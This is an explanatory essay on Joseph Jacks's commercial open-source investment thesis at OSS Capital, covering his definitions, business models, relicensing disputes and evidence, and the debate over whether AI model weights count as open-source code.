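# Joseph Jacks's Commercial Open-Source Investment Thesis and Its Extension to AI

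## What Jacks means by a commercial open-source company

Joseph Jacks is a technology investor who founded the venture capital firm OSS Capital in 2018. The firm invests only in companies built around open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on. Jacks predicts that such companies will replace those whose central software is proprietary. In an October 2024 TechCrunch interview, *Joseph Jacks bets on open source startups*, he adapted a line by the investor Marc Andreessen and said that open source "is eating software faster than software is eating the world." He has held this view since the firm began and later extended it to AI. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source software will eat everything in its path* (2018) presented the same prediction alongside that year's series of acquisitions of open-source companies.

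### Background

A software licence states what other people may do with a program's source code, the text that programmers write. An open-source licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the software for free (Levine and Li 2019, *Open Source*). The Open Source Definition, which the programmer Bruce Perens wrote in 1998, sets the conditions that such a licence must meet. One condition forbids discrimination between uses, so a licence that bars commercial use or bars competitors does not qualify. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than attribution. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code on the same terms. Both kinds let a rival sell the same software, which is where most disputes about commercial open source begin.

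Early in his career, Jacks worked at Talend, a data-integration company built on open-source code. He then founded Kismatic, one of the first companies to sell products around Kubernetes, a system Google released in 2014 for running applications across many machines. He also started KubeCon, the Kubernetes community's conference. In 2016 the software company Apprenda bought Kismatic, and Kismatic donated KubeCon to a non-profit foundation. A later start-up, Aljabr, did not succeed. By then Jacks was blogging about open-source companies and keeping COSSI, a public spreadsheet of the largest ones, but he had no experience as an investor.

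OSS Capital announced itself on 1 October 2018. Later that month Jacks told The Changelog, a software podcast, that it had already made about ten investments. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Joseph Jacks*, the firm took nearly three years to raise its first fund of $52 million, and almost all of the money arrived in 2021. By October 2024 the firm had made about 80 investments, most of them in very young companies. It had raised three funds of around $50 million each, and Jacks planned to close a fourth by early 2026. His founding partner is Heather Meeker, a lawyer who helped write version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License, a widely used open-source licence.

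### The definition

Jacks invests in what he calls commercial open-source software (COSS) companies. In *OSS Capital's Vision for Open Source*, Rometsch (2021) quotes the firm's definition of a COSS company as one that "would not exist without the parallel co-existence of a given Open-Source ..." Earlier, answering questions from users of DEV, a site for programmers, Jacks similarly wrote that a COSS company depends on a core open-source project, or a handful of them, "to justify its own existence."

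Both wordings define a COSS company by whether it would exist without the open-source project. Neither depends on how the company earns its money, so Jacks calls the term "business model agnostic". He told Rometsch that a COSS company could be selling ice cream, intellectual property or a cloud service.

Jacks sorts companies this way because he believes that dependence on an open project changes how a company has to operate, whatever it sells. In 2018 he put legal work first among the differences. A proprietary start-up can use a standard customer contract, such as the template that the start-up incubator Y Combinator gives its companies. A company that sells paid code on top of an open-source project has no such template, so its lawyers write custom terms. He put finance second. Jacks said that investors who put $20 million into a proprietary company would look for revenue, whereas in a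 COSS company they might look for five million more users of the free project. These are an investor's observations, offered without measurements, but they explain why he wanted a category with its own name, like "software as a service".

Jacks also uses an older term, open core, more broadly than its originator did. According to *Open Core Model Offers Best Opportunity* (2009), Andrew Lampitt of the software company Jaspersoft coined it for a specific business model. The vendor builds a free core product in the open with a community, owns all the copyrights in it, and sells premium features under a commercial licence. Jacks applies the term to any company based on an open technology and calls the rest closed core. Red Hat, which sells support for the Linux operating system, is a standard example of open core in Jacks's sense. It falls outside Lampitt's model because it does not own Linux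 and does not reserve features for paying customers.

The software lawyer Kyle Mitchell rejects the label. Mitchell (2019) wrote in *Open Core is Not a Good Story* that "open core" means proprietary software, and that companies use the phrase as a kind of apology for the closed part. He is often right about what the customer pays for. Jacks does not really deny this, and said in Console's *OSS & Investing* (2022) that his own investments benefit from putting closed source around open source. Mitchell's objection concerns what the company sells, while Jacks's term describes the open-source software the product is built on.

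### Four business models

Although the definition ignores business models, Jacks listed four of them for The Changelog in 2018.

- **Support subscriptions.** The company gives away all of its code and charges for support and services. Red Hat is his example.
- **Open core.** The company adds proprietary features to an open project. Jacks described this as a spectrum, since the closed layer can be thin or thick, and said that the industry had not agreed on what the term meant.
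- **Hardware distribution.** The company ships open-source software on physical equipment. Sourcefire did this with Snort, a program that detects network intrusions, and Cumulus Networks distributed its Linux-based operating system through makers of unbranded network switches.
- **Decentralised networks.** Users pay for a service that runs across a network, and part of the payment goes to the authors of the open-source projects involved. Jacks named Storj, a storage network, and said that this model was only beginning to emerge.

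Hosting has no separate entry, although charging customers to run open software for them is now a common way to make money from it. TechCrunch includes hosting in its account of open core, in which customers can run the core themselves for free and pay for hosting or extra features.

Jacks called the four models "necessary but not sufficient" and said that the firm had no favourite. In his answers on DEV, however, he wrote that open core had worked best over the previous 15 years. By Buteau's account, he wants the free core to be useful, unrestricted software that users can extend for themselves, rather than a cut-down trial.

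### Hard cases

Red Hat easily passes the test because it would not exist without Linux. The case also shows that a COSS company need not have created the project it depends on, or control it. Jacks distinguishes the company from the project. He told Console that Red Hat's business does not turn Linux into commercial software, because anyone else may use Linux too, for profit or not.

A firm that merely runs Linux on its servers is harder to exclude from Jacks's definition than it may seem. Jacks says that nearly every digital product depends on open source and that many of the big internet companies would not exist without it. Read literally, that would make them COSS companies. A commenter on LWN (2025), a news site about Linux and free software, similarly objected that a different, looser definition would include nearly the entire software industry, and another commenter added that it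 would include a supermarket.

Jacks plainly does not intend this, since he calls Google and Facebook closed core. His definition requires a *given* technology, so relying on open source in general is not enough. A supermarket that runs Linux would not qualify either, because it could switch to another operating system and carry on. In 2022 he told Console that a COSS company exists "in service of growing" a specific open-source technology. That wording excludes mere users far more firmly than the counterfactual does, and it is the better definition for his purposes, though not the one he usually gives.

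The two wordings give different results for GitHub. The company runs a website on which programmers store and share code using Git, an open-source tool that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had written earlier. The website is proprietary, but Jacks named Microsoft's purchase of GitHub among the large open-source outcomes of 2018. Pressed on the point in Sustain's *Commercial Open Source with Joseph Jacks* (2020), he said that GitHub had a "super tiny core" of open source inside a very thick proprietary crust, and that it still counted because the "existential definition is still true." That is consistent, since a site built for sharing Git projects could hardly exist without Git. But it means that a company can sell an entirely closed product and still belong to the category, so Jacks's totals for COSS companies may include such businesses. As of October 2024, OSS Capital's homepage,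 *OSSC for an open future*, put GitHub first in its list of companies whose founders had succeeded in the category.

Jacks's definition includes GitHub, whose website is closed source, but excludes a start-up that publishes all of its code under a source-available licence. Such a licence lets people read the code but restricts some uses, so it does not meet the Open Source Definition. Jacks told Rometsch that OSS Capital had turned down companies that called themselves COSS but had only ever used a source-available licence, because "open source" means something specific. The two judgements are consistent if the start-up's own code is its only core, because it then has no open-source technology to depend on.

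Jacks was not entirely comfortable with the rule. He allowed that refusing a company that used the Business Source License might be "splitting hairs" and said that the firm's thinking was still changing. That licence restricts commercial use only for a time. Goodwin's *Moving Away from Open Source* (2024) explains that each version must pass to an open-source licence within four years of its release. A version published on 1 January 2024 with a three-year term, for example, becomes open source on 1 January 2027. Each version has its own term, so users who want the newest one still face the restriction.

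Some companies start with an open-source licence and move to a restrictive one after people have come to depend on the software, a step known as relicensing. MongoDB, Elastic, Confluent, HashiCorp and Redis have all done this, according to *Open Charter gives open source users predictability amidst the licensing change trend* (Sijbrandij, 2024). Jacks still counts such companies as COSS, although his phrase "parallel co-existence" suggests that they should no longer qualify, since the current version of their software is not open source. In a 2021 conversation, he listed MongoDB and Elastic among the successful COSS companies and noted that both had adopted a source-available licence. In practice, he includes a company if it grew out of an open-source project, even if it later changed the licence.

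### The dispute over restrictive licences

Companies relicense mainly because of cloud providers. A provider such as Amazon can run an open-source database as a paid service and owe its developers nothing. In 2018 Meeker drafted the Commons Clause, a short text that a company adds to an open-source licence to withdraw the right to sell the software, including as a hosted service. FOSSA, a company run by Kevin Wang, published the clause, and Wang also advised OSS Capital. The company behind the Redis database applied the clause to some of its add-on modules, which caused an uproar.

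Jacks disagreed with at least the purpose of his partner's clause. He told The Changelog that trying to stop cloud providers from profiting from open code was "fundamentally wrong". He argued that the providers have no legal duty to give anything back and that they bring the software to millions of customers. He cited Doug Cutting, the creator of the data-processing system Hadoop, who had called it insane to expect contributions in proportion to benefit. Jacks thought open-source companies should compete by offering customers something better. On DEV, he similarly told start-ups worried about theft of their ideas to encourage competitors to build on the code.

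He still called the Commons Clause a "stepping stone". He valued the prospect of standard terms for the paid code around an open project, which would spare each company the cost of custom contracts. That aim is coherent, but the clause does little to serve it because it sets no terms for a company's paid features. Its main effect is to remove a permission that the open-source licence had granted, and Redis used it for exactly the purpose that Jacks opposed.

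By 2021 his view of source-available licences had softened, though only for companies that would otherwise publish nothing. He told Rometsch that letting customers read the code was a massive improvement for a closed company. He also credited Meeker with helping to write the licence that MongoDB and Elastic had adopted. But he rejected the argument, common among venture investors, that the rise of cloud computing justifies redefining open source.

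The programmer Drew DeVault takes a stricter view. In *So you want to compete with or replace open source*, DeVault (2024) argues that if only one company may profit from a program, outsiders have no reason to improve it for free, and the company loses the main advantage of open source. Jacks held a similar position in 2018. The problem for Jacks is that investors in a COSS company may well gain from exclusivity once the software is popular, and by then outside contributors have already done much of their work.

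OSS Capital now tries to deal with this by contract. According to Buteau's summary of a July 2024 interview, Changelog's *Open is the way* (2024), Jacks seeks consent rights that would require a portfolio company to get the fund's agreement before changing the licence of its core project, because relicensing can breach the community's trust. Sid Sijbrandij, the GitLab co-founder who runs a rival investment firm, Open Core Ventures, offers a different safeguard called the Open Charter, which legally commits a company to keeping its open-source code open. A consent right is weaker protection for users because the investor can waive it, and may prefer a restrictive licence for the sake of revenue.

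### "OSS Capital does not invest in open source"

Jacks made that statement to TechCrunch in October 2024. The interviewer had asked him about the view of Chad Whitacre, head of open source at the software company Sentry, that open source is a way of developing and distributing software and not a business model. Jacks agreed completely and described open source as a licensing paradigm, a way of developing technology and a philosophy. OSS Capital invests its clients' money in companies to multiply it, and he added that he was "very interested in making tons of money" himself.

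The distinction follows from Jacks's definition, which always involves a project and a company that depends on it. Investors can own shares in the company, but the project's licence gives everyone else the same right to use the code, so the fund's return has to come from whatever the company can sell beyond the code. When a DEV user asked him about RethinkDB, a database whose company had shut down, Jacks replied that a COSS company can run out of money or never find a working business model, while its code remains available to anyone who still wants to run it.

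## The argument that open companies will replace closed ones

Jacks has predicted two different futures for proprietary software. In 2021 he told Rometsch that he was "not a maximalist", that closed-core companies would exist for another hundred years, and that both approaches would succeed. By 2024 he was saying that open core would replace closed-core companies that sell software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet.

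In the 2021 version of the argument, Jacks predicted little more than growth. He expected COSS companies to appear in every kind of software and several of them to be worth over $100 billion, and both could happen while most software stayed closed. For the 2024 version to be true, closed companies must lose their customers to open ones. Jacks set no deadline, so no single year's figures can refute it, but if he is right, the open share of the market should at least be rising.

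Sid Sijbrandij's firm, Open Core Ventures (2023), also predicted that open core would become the default, accounting for 80% of venture-funded software companies, but it gave no date either. The forecast is also a business plan. According to the firm's *Mission & Vision*, it hopes to start 2,000 software companies a year itself, while investors fund about 4,000 new ones a year.

Jacks's argument, drawn from several interviews, is roughly that open code costs nothing to copy, so it spreads widely and creates a great deal of value. A company built on it can then prosper even if very few users pay. He also argues that users prefer software they can inspect and extend, and he expects open source to spread from infrastructure into applications for this reason as far more people learn to write software.

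### Value created and value captured

Jacks told SiliconANGLE that open-source software will always create "orders of magnitude more value than any constituent can capture". He included cloud providers and the software's authors among those constituents. He admitted to The Changelog that nobody could calculate the amount precisely.

The premise is plausible, but it explains why open source spreads, not why companies built on it would win. A company's revenue is the value its technology creates multiplied by the share it captures. If a closed company captures 30% of that value and an open one captures 1%, the open product has to create 30 times as much value to match its rival's revenue.

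Levine and Li recall that the open companies Red Hat, MySQL and XenSource were worth far less than their closed counterparts, Microsoft, Oracle and VMware. They say that valuations began to shift in the mid-2000s, as cloud computing let companies run open software as a service. *The State of Commercial Open Source 2025* (Boysel, Lavergne and Trifiro, 2025) quotes Bob van Luijt, a founder of the database company Weaviate, who accepts that an open company eats only a slice of the pie but says that with a strong product and brand, both the pie and the slice can be ten times larger. That may well be true of some companies, but Jacks's argument depends on it being true of most.

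Jacks agrees with Chad Whitacre, then at Sentry, that open source is not a business model. This leaves a gap in Jacks's argument, because free distribution can explain how software reaches a million users but not what the company can sell them.

### How few customers are enough

Jacks replies that a company needs to sell to only a few of a project's users. In 2018 he guessed that the conversion rate, the share of a project's deployments that become paying customers, ranged from a fraction of 1% to "maybe 3%-4% at the absolute most". He called these estimates anecdotal and said he wanted to collect hard data from companies such as Confluent, Docker and Cloudera.

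Revenue depends heavily on the share of deployments that pay. Suppose a project has 1,000,000 deployments and 1% of them pay $10,000 a year. The company has 10,000 customers and $100 million in revenue, enough to enter Jacks's COSSI list. If only 0.1% pay, revenue is $10 million. Both rates fall within Jacks's range, so his guess covers a company ready for the stock market as well as a fairly small business.

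Suppose a cloud provider hosts the same software, wins half of the 10,000 customers, and forces the company to cut its price by 20%. The company is left with 5,000 customers paying $8,000 each, or $40 million in revenue. It still has to fund the software's development, while the host does not. The host may also bring in new users, as Jacks points out, but deployments would have to reach 2.5 million for the company to earn $100 million again.

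Jacks wants companies to outdo their hosts, but Kyle Mitchell (2019) doubts that they can keep doing so. He describes it as a treadmill on which rivals get the open product for free and the company earns money only from what it does next. He observes that companies also respond by moving more of the value out of the open core and into closed add-ons. That may raise the conversion rate, but it weakens the free product that attracted the users.

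The conflict also affects how the company runs. In *Open Source as Costco*, Mitchell (2024) expects staff to fight over how much the closed side should spend on the open side, and shareholders to ask whether the open side serves the business at all.

### Whether users want open software

According to Buteau, Jacks argues that open products appeal to people who want control, extensibility and something they can inspect and trust. Open Core Ventures makes a similar claim, citing a 2022 Red Hat survey in which 82% of IT leaders were more likely to choose a vendor that contributes to open source. Red Hat sells open-source software. The question was also about a vendor's contributions, so a closed company that helps with Linux would benefit too. Jacks told Rometsch that most people use phone apps without knowing or caring whether they are open, but he expected that to change.

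Open products are not always cheaper than closed ones. Mitchell reproduces a comparison by Heather Meeker, Jacks's partner, in which the scheduling service Cal.com costs $15 per user per month and its closed rival Calendly costs $8 to $10. Customers who pay the difference may value openness, but the lower price gives others a reason to stay with Calendly.

Cal.com, in which OSS Capital had invested, has since moved away from open source. Its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet told Boysel and colleagues in 2025 that open source helped the company win sales on compliance, privacy and extensibility. On 14 April 2026, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet (2026) announced that the company would close its code because of AI-driven security threats but keep an open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists. Pumfleet wrote "Open source is dead" on LinkedIn the next day, according to FOSS Force.

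This is awkward for Jacks, since one of his own investments decided that public inspection of its code endangered its customers. The security explanation may be incomplete, though. It's FOSS reported that Cal.com had already rewritten its authentication and data-handling systems, so the public code differed considerably from what the company ran. Customers who read it were already learning less about the service than they might have thought. Defenders can also use the same AI tools on open code as attackers. The site noted that the 27-year-old flaw Pumfleet cited was in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, whose developers fixed it after an AI model found it.

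### From infrastructure to applications

According to Buteau, Jacks expected in 2018 that infrastructure software would move to open source first, then business applications, and that consumer apps would take longer. In 2021 he told Rometsch that the model would reach every layer. He could even imagine an open-core version of the food-delivery company DoorDash, but he conceded that the idea was not yet "remotely relevant" to businesses that mainly move people and goods.

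So far the evidence mostly supports the first step. Boysel and colleagues found that development tools and core infrastructure were over five times more likely to be commercial open source than closed. Business applications made up only 10% of the deals they studied. The investment firm Activant Capital notes that SAP, Salesforce and Workday thrive with closed products, and links the appeal of open source to how technical the users are. Sentry argues that community-run open source has won in shared infrastructure such as Linux and Kubernetes, while companies want more control over their own products. Sentry has a stake in that conclusion because it promotes a restrictive alternative called Fair Source.

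Aberman (2026), in *Why AI is the cheat code for open source*, argues that open source has done better in infrastructure than in applications because programmers can improve the development tools they use, while doctors, for example, usually cannot improve their medical-records software. AI coding agents now let doctors try. Aberman's firm, Open Core Ventures, has invested in OpenCoreEMR, which sells products around an open-source records system. He expects an open-core product to gradually displace Epic, the closed system with about 40% of the US hospital market. No other investor in the field has offered as concrete a route from infrastructure to applications, but it depends on hospitals trusting patient records to software that people without programming training have helped write.

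### A billion programmers, and AI

Jacks's last premise is that there will be many more programmers. In 2021 he put their number at about 30 million and expected roughly 1 billion within ten years, which would require growth of about 42% a year. He thought they would publish most of their software and, understanding open source from taking part in it, would start open companies in industries where the model then seemed out of place. To the objection that AI would write the code instead, he said, "I tend not to believe that." By October 2024 OSS Capital had set a goal of inspiring over a billion people to take part in open source by 2030.

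AI now writes a great deal of code, which Jacks doubted would happen. His forecast of the number of developers may still come true because of AI. Aberman estimates that there were about 35 million professional developers in early 2025, and reports that over 36 million new developers joined GitHub in the year to September 2025. Monthly active open-source contributors rose from 84,000 to 175,000.

Doubling is impressive, but 175,000 is tiny compared with the number of newcomers. More people making software does not necessarily mean more open source, because people who ask an agent to build a tool for their own use have no need to publish it or think about licences.

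AI coding agents also threaten the revenue side of the argument. Loeber, in *Open-Source Software in the Age of AI*, writes that the value of traditional software businesses is "cratering" as AI makes development faster. A closed company's rival can have an agent rebuild its product. An open-core company has the same problem, except that its rival gets the core for free, and its own customers can ask an agent to write the paid features. In the earlier example, if AI doubled deployments to 2 million but the conversion rate fell from 1% to 0.4%, revenue would drop from $100 million to $80 million.

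Aberman replies that customers will not build from scratch and will prefer an open platform that already handles their industry's rules. He may be right, but they could use the platform without paying its maker. Whitacre, who was gloomier, left the technology industry in May 2026 and wrote on his blog, *Open Path*, that AI "took the last of the wind out of my Open Source sails."

### What COSSI can show

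COSSI is Jacks's own evidence that the model works. His July 2018 post, *The $100B+ Commercial OSS Company Index (COSSI)*, limits the list to companies with revenue of at least $100 million over the previous calendar year or the last twelve months, or $25 million in a single quarter. Jacks said that six or seven companies had qualified in about 2014. The list had 37 companies in October 2018, and in 2021 he told Rometsch that more than 50 had passed $100 million.

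The spreadsheet now has 45 rows, with estimated revenue totaling $26.6 billion and estimated valuations totaling $214 billion. Databricks, Red Hat and MongoDB account for 45% of the total valuation. Some entries are out of date. For example, HashiCorp still appears as a publicly traded company, although IBM agreed to buy it in 2024.

The figures are also rough. Jacks wrote that he got revenues and valuations from investors and founders where he could, and otherwise used a rule of thumb he did not publish. His table lists revenue of $2 billion for Nicira, a networking company with 100 employees that VMware bought in 2012 for $1.26 billion. That figure presumably reflects what VMware later earned from the technology, so Nicira may never have met the entry rule on its own.

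COSSI's main problem is that it includes only companies that succeeded. Even with better figures, it could not give a success rate without the number of companies that tried. Jacks told Rometsch that there were fewer than 2,000 COSS companies in the world, which with 50 successes would suggest a rate of at least 2.5%. But that total seems to leave out companies that had already shut down, and it includes many that were too young to have succeeded or failed. Even a correct rate would be weak evidence that open companies will replace closed ones unless it could be compared with the rate for closed companies. In the same conversation, Jacks himself warned founders that copying a dozen successful companies invites survivor bias.

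Meeker's *Announcing COSSmology* introduced a public directory of over 1,000 COSS companies. The directory, which opened in May 2026, lists their projects, key people and funding histories. If its editors keep failed companies in it and record when they closed, researchers could follow all the companies that started in a given year.

### Jacks's market predictions

In 2021, Jacks also said that OSS Capital was launching an exchange-traded fund, which would let the public invest in listed COSS companies as a group. The fund is not among the three goals on the firm's October 2024 homepage.

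He named six listed companies: MongoDB, Elastic, Fastly, Cloudera, JFrog and Talend. He said an equally weighted basket of them had beaten a well-known index of cloud companies over the previous years. He gave no returns or start date, and JFrog had gone public only in September 2020. With only six stocks, one or two big winners could account for the whole result. Private-equity firms took two of the six, Cloudera and Talend, private before the end of 2021.

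His forecast that several COSS companies would be worth more than $100 billion has done better. Databricks, which grew out of the open-source data-processing system Spark, announced a funding round in September 2025 that valued it above that. This is one company rather than several, but he set no date for the forecast.

### The 2025 study

COSSI doesn't compare open companies with closed ones, but Boysel and colleagues do. They used investment records from 2000 to 2024 to follow more than 800 venture-backed COSS companies, and compared them with closed-source companies of similar age, location and sector. Their best-known results concern exits, the sales or stock-market listings through which investors get their money back.

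| Measure | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|
| Median valuation at stock-market listing (IPO) | $1.3 billion | $171 million |
| Median valuation at acquisition | $482 million | $34 million |
| Median time to IPO | 8 years | 5.6 years |
| Median time to acquisition | 5 years | 5 years |

The median valuations are about 7 times higher at IPO and 14 times higher at acquisition. The Linux Foundation (2025), which published the study, used the word "average" for these medians in its announcement.

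Boysel and colleagues limited the valuation comparison to US infrastructure companies founded after 2018. Open source was already strongest in infrastructure, so the result cannot show that open companies beat closed ones in applications. The date limit is harder to understand, because a company founded after 2018 could be at most about six years old when the data ended, yet the typical open-source IPO took eight years. If they applied the limit as described, their IPO figure rests on unusually fast companies, and probably very few of them. The summary also reports no evidence that open-source companies took longer to exit, which is hard to reconcile with eight years for open companies and 5.6 for closed ones.

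The early-stage results are less dramatic but more believable. At Series A, usually the first large funding round, COSS companies had a median valuation 1.6 times that of closed peers, and they were nearly twice as likely to reach that round from seed funding. This is good evidence that investors like open-source companies, but it doesn't show that the companies are better businesses, because investors set those valuations and may have funded only open-source founders whose projects were already popular.

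The study also found that 12% of the COSS companies had reached an acquisition or IPO. This figure is closer to a success rate than anything in COSSI, but it includes low-priced acquisitions as well as good ones, and many of the other 88% are still operating.

All three authors have a professional interest in the subject. Boysel works for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Lavergne is a partner at Serena, a venture firm that invests in open-source start-ups, and Trifiro founded COSSA, an alliance for such companies. In *Everything is awesome*, posted on LWN, a reader named Flozza (2025) said that a report with no downsides was marketing, and asked how the authors could ignore the disputes over restrictive licences. One of the authors replied that the study aimed to compare financial performance, that nobody should read it as a full audit of the industry, and that future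 editions would say more about licence changes. That is a fair answer about the study's purpose, but the authors call the evidence for outperformance "unequivocal" in their published conclusion.

Boysel and colleagues report that COSS companies raised $26.4 billion in 2024, but about 78% of that went to two companies, the AI developer xAI ($11.1 billion) and Databricks ($9.5 billion). The total includes xAI because their definition of open source is broad enough to cover AI companies that release their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. xAI would probably fail Jacks's own test, since it could exist without any particular open-source project.

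None of this measures how much COSS companies capture of the value they create, which is the weakest part of Jacks's argument. The Linux Foundation's 2026 follow-up survey, *What is your experience commercializing open source?*, asks founders about this, but the invitation contains no results.

The study allows a rough check on the 80% forecast. It counts 211 COSS funding deals in 2024. Even if every deal had gone to a different new company, that would be only about 5% of the 4,000 software companies that Open Core Ventures says investors fund each year. By amount invested, the trend since then has favoured closed companies. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both keep their leading models proprietary, received over 60% of the venture money committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026.

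## Why OSS Capital says model weights are not source code

Jacks defines a COSS company by its dependence on an open-source technology, so applying his definition to AI requires deciding what counts as open source in a model. In June 2023 OSS Capital began writing a separate standard for model weights because it held that weights are not source code. Meeker announced the project in *Toward an Open Weights Definition* and wrote that a recent post by Jacks on the subject had drawn significant interest.

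### The parts of an AI release

Developers make a language model by running training code on a very large collection of text, the training data. The code adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts the text well. Using the finished model also requires inference code, which calculates a response to a prompt from the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer that splits text into units, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. This definition does not require the training code or training data, which most developers keep private.

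In ordinary software, a compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that a computer runs. In a LessWrong discussion, *Open Source AI isn't Open Source*, one commenter compared a model to a compiled binary, which would make the training code and data its source. The Open Source Alliance, a group convened by Sam Johnston, similarly calls training data the true source in its *Open Weight Definition*. It adds that Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, would count both the software and the training data as source. Meeker instead says in Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment* that "there's no source", because nobody writes a model in a programming language.

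The training code and data come closest to the role of source code, since a developer would change them to build a different model. But a programmer can usually turn source code into a working program quickly and cheaply, while training a model is extremely expensive. Belshaw notes in *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?* that even DeepSeek's comparatively cheap R1 cost millions of dollars to train. Most users could not afford to rebuild a model even if they received everything used to make it. Meeker adds that models are very hard to reproduce even with the original materials.

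### The argument from readability

In the project's README, *Open Weights*, OSS Capital argues that open source succeeded in software because anyone with programming skills can read, debug and improve source code. Weights are large tables of numbers that people can neither read nor debug. The free software movement promises users four freedoms: to run, study, redistribute and modify a program. People can run and redistribute weights much as they can software, but OSS Capital describes studying and modifying them as "non-trivial, or functionally impossible".

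Model weights are indeed harder to read than source code. A programmer who wants a payroll program to use a new tax rate can find the line containing the old one and change it, but nobody can search a model for the number that makes it give Paris as the capital of France. The larger version of gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, has 117 billion weights. Someone reading one per second would need about 3,700 years to finish and would learn almost nothing about how the model works.

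But modifying a model's weights is "non-trivial" rather than "functionally impossible." Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the model's training on new examples, and it doesn't require the original data. For instance, a hospital could fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its own discharge notes so that it writes new ones in the hospital's format. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter responded to the comparison between weights and binaries by saying that most changes people want to make are possible, and easiest, with the weights alone.

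The practice is also very common. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University analysed about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and presented the results in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. Most of the models were built on existing ones, and about 2.5% of all models on the site were built on Alibaba's Qwen family. His search for models described as "open" returned some that did not belong, but the general pattern is hard to reconcile with the phrase "functionally impossible".

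Fine-tuning has limits. Bridgwater (2025), in *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity*, writes that users without the training data cannot fully remove what a model has already processed, nor entirely retrain or redesign it. If the hospital found that the original data included stolen patient records, it could train the model to stop repeating them, but it could not be sure that the records were gone. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, accepts that users can train a released model further but denies that they can fully customise it.

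The claim about study is stronger, though it depends on the state of the science. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network's internal calculations produce its output. With the weights, they can record and alter those calculations and see how the output changes, which customers of a closed service cannot do. This is closer to experimenting on an organism than to reading a program. In the Stanford interview, Meeker still called models a black box, but said that researchers were working on ways to unpack them and that success "could change everything". Her position is therefore more provisional than the one in the README. However, even good interpretability tools would not let a researcher identify which documents went into the training data.

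### What the project asks for

Meeker wanted a simple standard quickly, because developers and users were struggling to choose models without one. Toscano's later results support her concern. Nearly 60% of the models labelled "open" in his sample had no licence, so users could not tell what they were allowed to do with them.

The project has to define both the licence and the material that the developer must disclose, and Meeker called disclosure the most difficult part. The project's model licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces as the *Open Weights Permissive License Version 1.0.0*, lets people do anything with the weights that would otherwise infringe the licensor's copyright, patents or trade secrets. It grants no trademark or publicity rights. People who modify the weights may release the result on any terms they like, a provision that assumes weights can be modified. The text still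 has a placeholder for its web address.

OSS Capital rejects restrictions on use because it wants to preserve open source's rule against discrimination and "Freedom Zero", the freedom to run software for any purpose. The June 2023 version of *Open Weights* also warned that governments might ban AI because they saw it as a threat to their power. The later README drops that warning and says the definition may need revision if governments agree on standards.

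The project leaves privacy, ethics and rights in training data to others. Meeker and Jacks's firm considered these issues important but slow to settle and hard to handle through licence terms. Leaving them out keeps the standard short but leaves users with some legal risk. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that people with rights in the training data may still bring claims when the weights carry a permissive licence. A start-up could comply fully with the Open Weights licence and still face a dispute with a publisher whose books the developer had used.

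OSS Capital also has no plan for a share-alike, or copyleft, licence, and says only that such licensing does not translate well to weights. One likely reason is that software copyleft requires distributors to provide source code, and OSS Capital holds that weights have none. Another is that copyleft depends on copyright. A forum user quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of April 2024 argued that copyright may not cover weights because they are mathematical calculations, and suggested using contracts instead. If copyright does not cover weights, nobody could enforce copyleft through a copyright licence. A permissive licence would lose much less, since it mostly grants permission that people would then not need.

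Share-alike is still coherent for model weights despite both reasons. A licence could require anyone who distributes a fine-tuned model to release the new weights on the same terms, without involving source code, but a court might not enforce it.

Some people question whether weights need a new licence. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) also treats weights as distinct from code, but classifies them as data and recommends existing open-data licences. Many developers use software licences for weights, and Apache 2.0 covered about 23% of Toscano's sample.

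### Four definitions compared

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, took a different approach. OSS Capital had promised to sponsor OSI's work. OSI's 2024 Open Source AI Definition keeps all four freedoms. So that people can exercise them, developers must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They do not have to release all the data. OSI argues on its question-and-answer page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

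The Open Source Alliance reserves "open source" for models released with their data. Its 2025 draft Open Weight Definition covers models released without their data, and adapts the ten conditions of the Open Source Definition to weights with as few changes as possible. According to Bridgwater, the draft protects the freedoms to use and share, the same two that OSS Capital thought would carry over to weights.

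In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) published a four-tier scheme for AI openness. The top two tiers, both called open source, require training code as well as weights. They differ in whether the developer must release all the training data or may describe the parts it cannot share. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence. "Weights Available AI" covers the same material under a licence that restricts use.

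Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss show where the definitions differ. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and called it open source, while gpt-oss has an Apache 2.0 licence.

| Definition | What the developer must provide | Share-alike terms | Llama 3.1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Weights, 2023 | Weights; Meeker called further disclosure the hardest question | None offered | Fails | Passes on licence terms |
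| Open Source Initiative, 2024 | Weights, training and inference code, detailed data information | Allowed | Fails | Fails |
| Open Weight Definition, 2025 | Weights in the form people actually use | Allowed | Fails | Passes |
| G7, 2026 | Depends on the tier | Allowed | Weights Available AI | Open Weights AI |

None of the four lets a developer call a model "open" while restricting its use, which rules out Llama 3.1. Meta's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask for separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Few companies are that large, but the rule still discriminates between users. Meta also attached an acceptable-use policy and required developers who used Llama to train other models to begin those models' names with "Llama". *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) adds that the licence is explicitly revocable.

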